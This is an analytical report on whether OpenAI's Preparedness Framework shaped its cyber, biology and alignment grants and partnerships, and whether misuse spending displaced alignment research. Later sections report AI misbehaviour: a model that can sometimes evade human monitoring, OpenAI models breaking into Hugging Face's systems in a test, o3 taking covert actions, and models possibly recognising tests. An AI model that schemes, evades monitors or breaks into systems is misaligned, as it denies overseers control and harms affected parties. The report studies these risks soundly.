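The Cybersecurity Grant Program opened six months before OpenAI published its first framework and four months before it announced the team that would carry out that framework. Nothing in the launch announcement suggests that OpenAI's staff were already working from an unpublished list of risks, though they could have been. OpenAI justified the grants with an old saying in cybersecurity, that a defender must be right every time and an attacker only once. It did not mention catastrophic risk or thresholds.

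Through its cybersecurity grants, OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do in cybersecurity, which its Preparedness Framework later required. The grants may have influenced the category, or an earlier concern may have led to both. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that more than 50 outside experts had helped test GPT-4, in fields including cybersecurity and biological risk.

Government pressure also came before the categories. In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would test their models, partly with outsiders' help, for risks including biological and chemical weapons, hacking and self-replication. OpenAI described its first framework as one way of keeping those promises. If the same pressure led OpenAI both to write the categories and to look for partners, it would have ended up with both even if neither caused the other.

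### Three descriptions of the Los Alamos study

OpenAI announced in July 2024, when the framework was already in place, that the Los Alamos study would follow it. The plan to test both experts and novices fits the 2023 thresholds well. A model reached Medium if it meaningfully helped existing experts create a known threat, and High if it did the same for anyone with basic training. But OpenAI had used the same two groups in its written test of GPT-4, which it must have designed before the framework came out, since it published the test only weeks afterward.

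The announcement also cited a White House executive order and commitments that companies made at an AI summit in Seoul, so the framework was one of three official reasons. Two later OpenAI publications described the work without mentioning the framework. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) called it a "successful earlier collaboration" on the risk of bioweapons, almost a year before the results came out. *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) presented it as a study of how scientists can use AI safely, alongside OpenAI's efforts to speed up science.

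OpenAI seems to choose its explanation to suit the occasion, so its 2024 citation of the framework is fairly weak evidence of why the study happened. The study's design is better evidence that the framework, or the thinking behind it, shaped what the study measured.

### Ratings and money in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's commitments came much closer in time to its risk classifications. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on February 5, and the same day it committed $10 million in credits and began Trusted Access for Cyber. It rated Astra Critical on September 1 and pledged $1 billion two days later.

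The risk categories also have a clear causal link to Trusted Access, because the High rating brought restrictions and defenders wanted an exemption from them. OpenAI might have restricted its models without a formal rating, but the framework explains the timing of the restrictions and why OpenAI counts vetting as a safeguard.

The credits are less clearly linked to the risk categories. OpenAI must contribute to cyber defence once a model reaches High, and $10 million in credits is an obvious way to do so. But OpenAI had already given credits in 2023, when it had no such duty. It also made both commitments on the day it released a new model, so they could have served marketing as well as safety. OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026, when its models had not crossed a new cyber threshold but Anthropic had started a rival programme, Glasswing.

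In biology, the framework requires OpenAI to contribute to pandemic preparedness only when a model reaches Critical. OpenAI held its summit and invested in biosecurity companies well before that. It may have acted early because it expected its models to improve, but the framework did not require it to do so.

### The tracked risk without a programme

AI self-improvement is the third tracked category. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if for several months it cuts the time needed to advance one model generation to a fifth of what it was in 2024.

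If tracking a risk were enough to produce partnerships, OpenAI should have grants or credits for outsiders who work on this one. It does not appear to have any comparable programme. These are the nearest things:

- Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* covered OpenAI's decision to publish data on how far it has automated its own research.
- UK AISI and Apollo Research tested Astra's alignment before release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).
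- OpenAI gave money to The Alignment Project, an existing research fund led by UK AISI. Business Today (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that this "does not create a new program or selection process".
- OpenAI's safety fellowship gives priority to "agentic oversight", or supervising AI that acts over many steps, and to "high-severity misuse domains", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026).

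All of these could make self-improving AI safer, but none is for self-improvement in the way that Daybreak is for hacking.

OpenAI may not have had time to set up partnerships or grants on self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released with a High rating in that category (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and it came out on November 17, 2026, less than three weeks ago. In cybersecurity, however, OpenAI announced its credits on the day of the first High rating.

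The framework also requires less for self-improvement. At the High level, OpenAI must have strong security controls but has no duty to help anyone outside the company. It is also hard to say whom OpenAI would help. A water company can protect itself against hackers and a vaccine maker can prepare for an epidemic, but AI research would speed up inside OpenAI, where outsiders could study it only by seeing trade secrets. So tracking a risk is not enough to produce a programme, though it could still matter for risks that outsiders can defend against.

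### What happened to the dropped risks

OpenAI removed persuasion and nuclear risk from its tracked list in April 2025. Its *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the revised list, rated the models in only the three remaining categories.

#### Persuasion

According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached the Medium level for persuasion when the company stopped specifically evaluating them for it. A model at that level could be about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper.

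OpenAI had little outside work on persuasion that the change could have ended. The closest thing to a grant programme was a $2 million fund that OpenAI and Microsoft set up in May 2024 to teach voters and vulnerable groups about AI. OpenAI does not appear to have offered grants on persuasion since April 2025. It pointed instead to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject.

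Persuasion was a tracked category for 16 months without attracting anything like the cyber grants. This is better evidence than the lack of grants after tracking ended, because there was no programme to cancel.

#### Nuclear risk

Outside work on nuclear matters grew after OpenAI stopped tracking the risk. In its safety document for o1, OpenAI had written that it used no classified information and that a full evaluation would need the US Department of Energy. In January 2025, it agreed to put o1 or a similar model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that researchers from three national laboratories would share. It promised to review nuclear security uses selectively, with advice from OpenAI researchers who have security clearances. It also expected the agreement to lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

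OpenAI dropped the category three months later, partly because fully studying the risk requires a classified setting. By August, the Venado supercomputer was using OpenAI's models on a classified network, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal (NNSA, 2025).

The laboratories are using OpenAI's models for national security research, which is different from testing whether a model could help someone build a bomb. The deal therefore does not mean that OpenAI's research on nuclear risk grew. OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from the wider safety work it expected. Los Alamos National Laboratory attributed the deal to the government's needs. Its director, Thom Mason, wanted new technology because threats to the country were becoming "more complex and more pressing".

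### Grants for risks that OpenAI does not track

OpenAI also funds outsiders to study subjects that were never tracked categories. *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (OpenAI, 2025) offered up to $2 million, twice the original cyber fund, and OpenAI later reported more than 1,000 applications. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (OpenAI, 2026) offered $5 million. OpenAI (2026) also set up an exchange for outside research on AI's economic effects.

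The largest of these programmes, NextGenAI, began a month before the April 2025 revision. OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research* describes it as a group of universities whose 15 founding academic partners included Harvard, Oxford and MIT. OpenAI supports the group with research grants, computing funds and access to its models. It did not organise the programme by risk category.

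OpenAI therefore spends money on some risks that it does not track. The two grant programmes are more likely a response to public concern about young people and mental health than to any safety framework.

### Did Anthropic and Google DeepMind do the same?

Rival companies wrote their own policies, so if they formed similar partnerships, OpenAI's partnerships are less likely to have resulted from its particular risk categories.

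In cybersecurity, the companies worked with the same partner before any of them had published such a policy. In August 2023, DARPA announced that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would support its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and fix software flaws. Anthropic published its first policy a month later, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Anthropic's later work is a better test. Its October 2024 policy listed cyber operations as a subject to investigate but set no binding threshold. Anthropic still went on to start Glasswing, which resembles OpenAI's restricted access for defenders. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic revised its policy several times in between, but it suggests that a company with a powerful hacking model may look for trusted defenders even without a formal risk category.

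Nuclear risk is weak evidence that the risk categories caused partnerships, because Anthropic and OpenAI already differed when both tracked it. Anthropic began working with NNSA to test its models for nuclear risk in 2024, when OpenAI also tracked that risk but had no such project. OpenAI later dropped the category, while Anthropic's policy kept nuclear weapons alongside chemical and biological ones. In August 2025, Anthropic and NNSA announced a tool that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and OpenAI announced nothing similar.

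In biology, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined OpenAI in supporting the British government's proposed AI Biosecurity Lab, though each of the three companies has its own policy.

The companies did not write their policies independently, which weakens the comparison. OpenAI took the idea of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports partly from Anthropic, and some of its criteria from Meta. It also credits METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, with first proposing policies of this kind. The companies' similar partnerships could therefore come from similar risk categories, but they are still evidence against the narrower claim that OpenAI's own wording was decisive.

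### What governments asked for

Governments influenced OpenAI through promises, orders and laws, which asked for different things:

| Source of pressure | What it asked for | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Tests before release, including some by outsiders | Voluntary, with no enforcement |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Reports on safety tests of the largest models; help from the national laboratories in evaluating AI | No; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
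| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A published safety framework, with thresholds for severe risks | Yes, but voluntary |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A published framework and reports of serious incidents | Yes; in force since January 2026 |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, normally with independent testers | Yes; signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding |

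None of these requires OpenAI to fund cyber defenders or sponsor vaccine research. They mostly concern testing and disclosure, so they explain OpenAI's work with outside evaluators better than they explain its grants and credits.

The executive order probably helped start the Los Alamos study, since both partners mentioned the order. But the laboratory finished the work after the order was revoked, and paid for it from its own research fund. The Seoul commitments came only seven weeks before the announcement and did not single out biology. They probably only gave OpenAI another reason to cite.

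California's law and the European code came too late to explain partnerships that began before the middle of 2025. The European code also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to persuasion, but OpenAI does not appear to have started an outside programme on manipulation. Even in the document it wrote for the law and the code, OpenAI says only that it "may" ask outside experts for help.

Since the order was revoked, the American government has shown more interest in using AI than in testing it. In December 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of Energy linked to the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI. The department announced agreements with 24 organisations that day, including Anthropic and Google. NNSA separately asked AI developers and others for ideas on long-term partnerships, including work on "self-improving AI models" for physics and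 engineering, although OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger.

### Follow the customers

Commercial interest explains the overall pattern at least as well as the tracked categories do:

| Subject | Tracked after April 2025? | Can OpenAI sell related products? | Outside programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Very large |
| Biology | Yes | Yes | Large |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not to outside defenders | None comparable |
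| Persuasion | No | No obvious defensive product | No grants found |
| Nuclear security | No | Yes, to governments | Use of models, with little public risk research |
| Mental health and teenagers | No | No obvious product | Research grants |

Every row except the last fits the rule that OpenAI builds large programmes where the partners could also become customers. On OpenAI's *Safety* news page, the GPT-6 Cyber announcement even carries the label "Product".

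These are only six cases, and the commercial explanation is partly circular. OpenAI can sell special access to cyber and biology models because it restricts the public ones, and it restricts those because of the framework. Commercial interest also doesn't explain well the Los Alamos study, which brought in no obvious revenue, or the early grants to researchers who published unflattering results. The most likely explanation is that safety concerns and government requests led OpenAI into these fields, and that commercial interest helps explain why some programmes grew so large.

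### Verdicts

The table separates starting a programme from shaping its size, form or timing. Its last column names a document that could settle the matter.

| Programme | Did the categories start it? | Did they shape it? | Strength of evidence | Deciding document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Grant Program, 2023 | Almost certainly not | Not at first | Strong | OpenAI's internal approval of the fund |
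| Los Alamos study | Perhaps, along with the executive order | Yes, in what it set out to measure | Moderate | The agreement between OpenAI and the laboratory |
| Biodefense summit | Perhaps | Probably its timing, as models neared High | Weak | The invitation and agenda |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Probably | Yes, in form and timing | Strong on form | The Safeguards Report for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| $10 million in cyber credits | Perhaps | Probably their timing | Moderate | The budget request |
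| $1 billion Daybreak pledge | No; Daybreak already existed | Perhaps its timing; size unknown | Moderate on timing, none on size | Papers showing when and how OpenAI chose the sum |
| GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense | Partly; drug companies were also a market | Yes, in the vetting of users | Moderate | The original product plan |
| Investments in Valthos and Red Queen Bio | Unknown | Unknown | Weak | The investment memos |
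| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Probably not; the government announced and leads it | Perhaps, through the terms of access | Moderate on the start, weak on form | The agreement between OpenAI and the government |

Most of these documents are internal to OpenAI, which has no duty to release them. The Los Alamos agreement may be easier to get, because the laboratory belongs to the US government and anyone can send NNSA a freedom-of-information request. The agency could withhold commercial details, but a dated statement of work listing the study's purposes would show whether the partners planned the study around OpenAI's thresholds or added the framework only when they wrote the announcement. British law gives the public a similar right to ask about the biosecurity lab.

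## What research did these commitments enable or displace?

OpenAI's spending on biology and cybersecurity made some research possible, though less than the headline sums suggest. It may also have displaced alignment research, which tries to prevent AI systems from pursuing aims their developers did not intend. There is little evidence that biology and cybersecurity took money from alignment research. The evidence that they compete with alignment research for staff time is somewhat better but still indirect.

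### What displacement requires

One kind of work displaces another only if both need the same scarce resource, such as money, staff time, access to models or leaders' attention. A claim of displacement also needs a plausible account of how that resource would otherwise have been used. A large biology budget alongside a small alignment budget is not enough to show that either condition is met.

Suppose a funder gives $10 million each to biology and alignment in one year, then $50 million to biology and $10 million to alignment in the next. These invented figures fit at least three stories:

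| What lies behind the extra $40 million for biology | What alignment would otherwise have received | Effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A donor gave it for biology alone | $10 million | None |
| The funder had $60 million and would otherwise have split it evenly | $30 million | Loses $20 million |
| The biology programme persuaded the board to spend more on all safety work | $5 million | Gains $5 million |

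A rival programme can displace alignment funding even when the alignment budget grows every year, because the budget might have grown more without it.

A university laboratory could not have used OpenAI's $10 million in API credits to pay alignment researchers. The credits use computing capacity, which alignment researchers also need, but OpenAI might otherwise have sold that capacity to customers or used it to train its next model.

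### What OpenAI has paid for outside alignment research

In December 2023, the month it published its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI announced $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It ran the programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. As OpenAI described it in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could get between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. OpenAI was particularly interested in three problems:

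- Weak-to-strong generalisation: how a powerful model behaves when its supervisors are less capable than it is.
- Interpretability: understanding what happens inside a model, perhaps well enough to build a lie detector for AI.
- Scalable oversight: using AI to help people check work that is too complex for them to judge alone.

Tax records only partly show where the money went. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, paid $7,610,333 in grants in 2024, up from $2,641,712 in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page in a funding database, lists individual awards, including 22 dated 2025. Those 22 add up to exactly the 2024 total, so they are almost certainly the 2024 payments.

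Fourteen of the 22 were "Superalignment Research Grants", worth $4,927,000 together, or 65 percent of the total. Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley got $950,000 each, Stanford $524,000 and Harvard $518,000. The smallest award, $102,000, went to the University of Michigan. The records don't include project titles, so they don't show which of OpenAI's three problems the recipients worked on.

None of the 22 grants has a stated purpose in biology or cybersecurity. The alignment grants alone totaled nearly five times the original cybersecurity fund, even though OpenAI's framework already tracked both biology and cybersecurity as risk categories.

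The $4.9 million is about half of what OpenAI had announced. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy. The tax figures are consistent with this but do not confirm it, because OpenAI could have paid some grants in another year or through another part of the company.

OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024 and does not appear to have held a second round of the team's Fast Grants. The loss of the team that ran the grants is a simpler explanation than displacement by biology and cybersecurity, which is unlikely because OpenAI had no biology grant programme at the time and its cybersecurity programme was much smaller than the Fast Grants.

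#### A fund where the subjects do compete

The 2024 grants also included $1 million for an "AI Safety Fund", apparently the industry fund with that name backed by OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum. That fund had a little over $10 million in total for all subjects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* covers a round that drew more than 100 proposals. The winning projects included tests of AI agents' hacking skills, a comparison of people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI, and an uplift study on industrial control systems. SecureBio received funding to test whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. A University of Toronto project on how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents was closer to alignment research.

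The Forum's grants drew on a limited pool of money, so money spent on a hacking test could not go to other projects. But no one can tell whether good alignment projects missed out on funding unless the Forum publishes the proposals it rejected.

#### The Alignment Project

OpenAI made its next large grant for alignment in February 2026, giving $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, the fund led by UK AISI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts this at about £5.6 million of a fund of more than £27 million, or roughly a fifth. The fund supports work in fields including game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, usually with £50,000 to £1 million per project. At those sizes, OpenAI's share could pay for between five and 112 projects.

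OpenAI's money let the fund support more proposals that experts had already reviewed, which is good evidence that it enabled research. The UK AI Security Institute lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and bodies linked to the Canadian and Australian governments among the other backers. One of them might have provided some of the money if OpenAI hadn't.

The table puts the main alignment grants beside the biology and cyber commitments:

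| Date | Commitment | Sum | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Cybersecurity Grant Program | $1 million | Cash or API credits | Cybersecurity |
| December 2023 | Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million with Schmidt; at least $4.9 million from OpenAI | Grants, including fellowships | Alignment |
| 2024 | AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Cash | Mixed, with much testing of dangerous capabilities |
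| February 2026 | Credits for cyber defenders | $10 million | API credits | Cybersecurity |
| February 2026 | The Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Grant | Alignment |
| June 2026 | OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience grants | Over $130 million | Grants | Biology, cybersecurity, model safety and young people |
| September 2026 | Daybreak pledge | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support | Cybersecurity |
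| October 2026 | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Credits for computing and models | Biology |

Among the cash grants in the table with a known subject, alignment received more than biology and cybersecurity until the Foundation began making large grants in 2026. Biology and cybersecurity received far more in credits and subsidised access.

OpenAI also runs smaller programmes that each cover several subjects. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) compared one of them, the safety fellowship, with programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta. If the number of places is fixed, a fellow who studies bioweapons takes a place that someone working on oversight could have had.

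In August 2026, OpenAI chose 14 organisations from more than 400 applicants to share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each. Each also gets up to $1 million in API credits. One recipient, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, will study how model developers and biosecurity experts can share information about AI threats across borders. Its staff told Scientific American (*OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to*) that laws differ between countries and that people need to know what they may discuss.

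### The Foundation's billion

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than these programmes. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, as an early part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* contrasted this with the nonprofit's past expenses, which fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit company.

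OpenAI's "AI resilience" programme aims to help society cope with the risks of AI. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs it, announced in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants covering biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* does not break down the total by area.

The Foundation's other large announcements in 2026 include $100 million for Alzheimer's research and $250 million for studying AI's economic effects, both reported by Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, added more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 community nonprofits that will share $50 million. If all of this counts towards the first $1 billion, the shares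 are roughly:

| Purpose | Announced | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI's economic effects | $250 million | 25% |
| Alzheimer's disease and health data | Over $225 million | 22.5% |
| AI resilience, all four areas | Over $130 million | 13% |
| Community nonprofits | $50 million | 5% |
| Everything else | Up to $345 million | Up to 34.5% |

Health and economics receive much more of the Foundation's money than biological threats do. The largest biosecurity grant with a public figure seems to be $17.2 million for SecureBio, or 1.7 percent of the $1 billion. The percentages are only a guide, because some of these grants may last several years and the $1 billion is a minimum.

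The share for alignment research is unknown. If the four resilience areas got equal amounts, model safety would receive about $33 million, more than four times OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project. But model safety also includes independent testing and industry standards, so alignment would get only part of that.

#### What SecureBio's grant buys

SecureBio looks for new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. It does not have to choose in advance which pathogens to look for, so it could detect an engineered one that nobody was expecting. The process now takes 14 days from sample to result. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* describes a plan to cut this to three days within a year and extend the swab programme to three more cities.

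The grant to SecureBio is one of the clearest cases of OpenAI-linked money paying for work that would otherwise have been delayed. SecureBio's laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because sequencing supplies are expensive. Most of the speed gain will come from better transport, automation and data handling, so the grant pays more for operations than for new research. It also pays for attempts to defeat the detection system and for checks on whether the system misses whole classes of virus.

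SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models, so the grant could compromise its independence. Its testing team has separate leadership and budgets, and the grant doesn't limit what anyone there can publish. If the testers hope for further grants, they could still be a little gentler, even though no one has asked them to be.

### A shortage of people

The Foundation's planned spending is more than 130 times what it gave away in 2024, when it reported having one employee. An organisation growing this fast is probably limited more by staff than by money, because somebody has to find good projects, investigate them and recommend them to the board.

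*Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, an undated job notice from the OpenAI Foundation, describes the Foundation's resilience team as small, with "many workstreams". The Foundation was looking for a "founding grantmaker" for model safety, who would cover alignment, interpretability, independent evaluations and ways to control AI. Model safety therefore seems to have lacked a dedicated grantmaker when the programme began. Because a small team has limited time, its work on biosecurity grants may well have delayed some alignment funding. The Foundation's decision to recruit suggests that it saw the staff shortage as temporary, not as a reason to avoid the subject.

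Zaremba moved from OpenAI's frontier research to resilience in March 2026. He told Heath that "there is no way to align fire", arguing that society has to withstand a technology's effects as well as improve the technology. In his June essay, he wrote that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which he now considers "only one part of the puzzle". This is direct evidence that a senior figure's attention moved towards resilience. It is weaker evidence that alignment research was displaced, because Zaremba's earlier work included robotics and the origins of OpenAI's reasoning models, and his new job includes funding model safety.

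In September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, had joined its board.

#### What researchers inside OpenAI have reported

The best-known complaint from a former employee is about products rather than biology. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike wanted more work on preparedness and security as well as alignment, which suggests he thought all three were neglected and didn't see the other two as taking resources from alignment. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported after Leike and Sutskever left that the team never received it.

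The Associated Press reported a later dispute that was also not about a shortage of resources. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. One reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, an outside evaluator.

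#### Counting papers

Work on misuse does not appear to have crowded out alignment in companies' published research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five AI companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They found that the companies, including OpenAI, increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias.

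This is the opposite of what one would expect from crowding out, though "alignment" in such counts includes ordinary work on making chatbots follow instructions. An earlier review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), found few or no papers on some subjects more closely related to concerns about misalignment, including the study of models that researchers deliberately misalign to learn how the problem arises.

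Both reviews end before OpenAI made its largest biology and cyber commitments. Published papers are also an imperfect measure of staff time, because a company may keep its findings secret, and months of work on a monitor may produce one page of a system card.

### How misuse could crowd out misalignment

A critic could reasonably argue from the framework itself that staff who are short of time before a launch will put work on biology and cybersecurity ahead of work on misalignment. The framework requires OpenAI to finish tests and safeguards for biology and cybersecurity before a release. Sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards, which are central to misalignment, are only research categories, with no thresholds that could delay a release. In 2025, OpenAI moved autonomous replication from a tracked category to a research category.

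Measurement adds to this pressure, because hidden aims in a model are much harder to test for than the ability to answer virology questions, particularly if the model can detect that it is being tested. A manager who has to show progress will find it easier to justify another cyber evaluation than work on hidden aims.

The critic can also point to a July 2026 test in which OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face's systems with no outside criminal directing them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) covered the Daybreak pledge alongside the release of Astra, a model that can sometimes evade human monitoring. OpenAI was offering $1 billion to help outsiders defend themselves while its ability to supervise its own models was in doubt. None of its outside alignment programmes comes close to that size.

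Biodefence grants could reduce pressure on OpenAI to fix its models or slow down, because the company can cite them as proof that it takes the danger seriously. Even if a grant pays for an early-warning system that limits an epidemic, other risks would remain, such as a model that deceives its developers.

### Why the case is incomplete

The argument about deadlines is the strongest of these, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to test it, such as staff hours or computing use by subject. The budget comparison is much weaker, because most of the $1 billion comes in forms that could not fund a mathematician or an interpretability laboratory.

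The required skills also differ. A virologist who writes questions about failed experiments would not otherwise be studying a model's hidden aims. Skills overlap more among the engineers who build monitors, train models to refuse and run red-teaming exercises, so any displacement inside OpenAI most likely happened there.

But much of what those engineers build serves both purposes. Resistance to prompt injection, the subject of the Berkeley grant, also helps keep a model following its instructions. A cyber test of whether a model can break out of a sandbox is useful whether a criminal or the model itself initiates the attempt. At the High level, the cybersecurity category also requires protection against a misaligned model.

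OpenAI has used a training method called deliberative alignment against both misuse and scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. The method, introduced in 2024, teaches reasoning models the text of OpenAI's safety rules and helps them refuse dangerous requests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that o3 took covert actions in 13 percent of test cases before training with a version of the method and 0.4 percent afterwards. They warned that the drop might partly reflect the model learning to recognise tests.

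OpenAI continued alignment research after it dissolved the superalignment team. In its announcement about The Alignment Project, the company argued that it should do the research that requires advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders explore theories that may not fit its plans. This division of labour is sensible, but it makes outsiders depend on OpenAI for any question that requires its best models.

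OpenAI's newest programme, which addresses part of that problem, sets rules for the four groups that will assess alignment and monitoring from inside the company. The rules cover a secure workspace, talks with employees, disputes and publication. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026). If access stays narrow, OpenAI's restrictions may hold back outside alignment research more than any biology or cyber programme does.

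FAR.AI, which studies alignment and has tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had raised more than $30 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and others. Groups that OpenAI turns down can sometimes get money from other funders too. This makes displacement across the whole field less likely, but it also means OpenAI enabled less research than its list of grantees implies.

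### A ledger

The best-documented displacement is within cybersecurity. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was changing its grant programme "to focus on large-scale deployment of our models", in a notice reposted in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. The programme had paid universities for research, but the new credits went first to companies. Because the change happened within one programme, it is fairly easy to say what that programme would otherwise have funded.

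The Daybreak pledge has no entry of its own below because it pays for using models and not for studying them.

| Judgment | Research | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly enabled | Santa Cruz's tests of AI network defenders | The researchers thanked OpenAI for credits and funding, and needed thousands of model calls |
| Clearly enabled | Trail of Bits' methods for finding software flaws | OpenAI supplied the restricted models, and the company published methods and counts of accepted patches |
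| Clearly enabled, results still to come | SecureBio's faster detection of pathogens | A $17.2 million grant pays for supplies and improvements; the lab had been running below capacity |
| Plausibly enabled | Berkeley's defence against prompt injection | OpenAI was one of nine supporters |
| Plausibly enabled | The Los Alamos pilot | OpenAI gave models and technical help, but the laboratory paid, and o1 was already on public sale |
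| Plausibly enabled | The trial of 153 novices | OpenAI staff helped with design and operations; others ran the trial and supplied most of the models |
| Plausibly displaced | Small academic projects in cybersecurity | OpenAI turned its grant programme towards deployment, though it still takes research proposals |
| Plausibly delayed | The Foundation's first grants for model safety | A small team handled several subjects before it had a dedicated grantmaker for this one |
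| Undetermined | A second round of Superalignment Fast Grants | None seems to have followed, but the end of the team explains this better than biology or cyber spending does |
| Undetermined | OpenAI's own research on sandbagging and hidden aims | Release deadlines favour biology and cybersecurity, but there are no public figures on staff or computing by subject |
| Undetermined | Alignment proposals that the AI Safety Fund turned down | The money was limited, but the rejected proposals are not public |
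| Undetermined | Research at the UK AI Biosecurity Lab | The lab had no director or start date when the government announced it |
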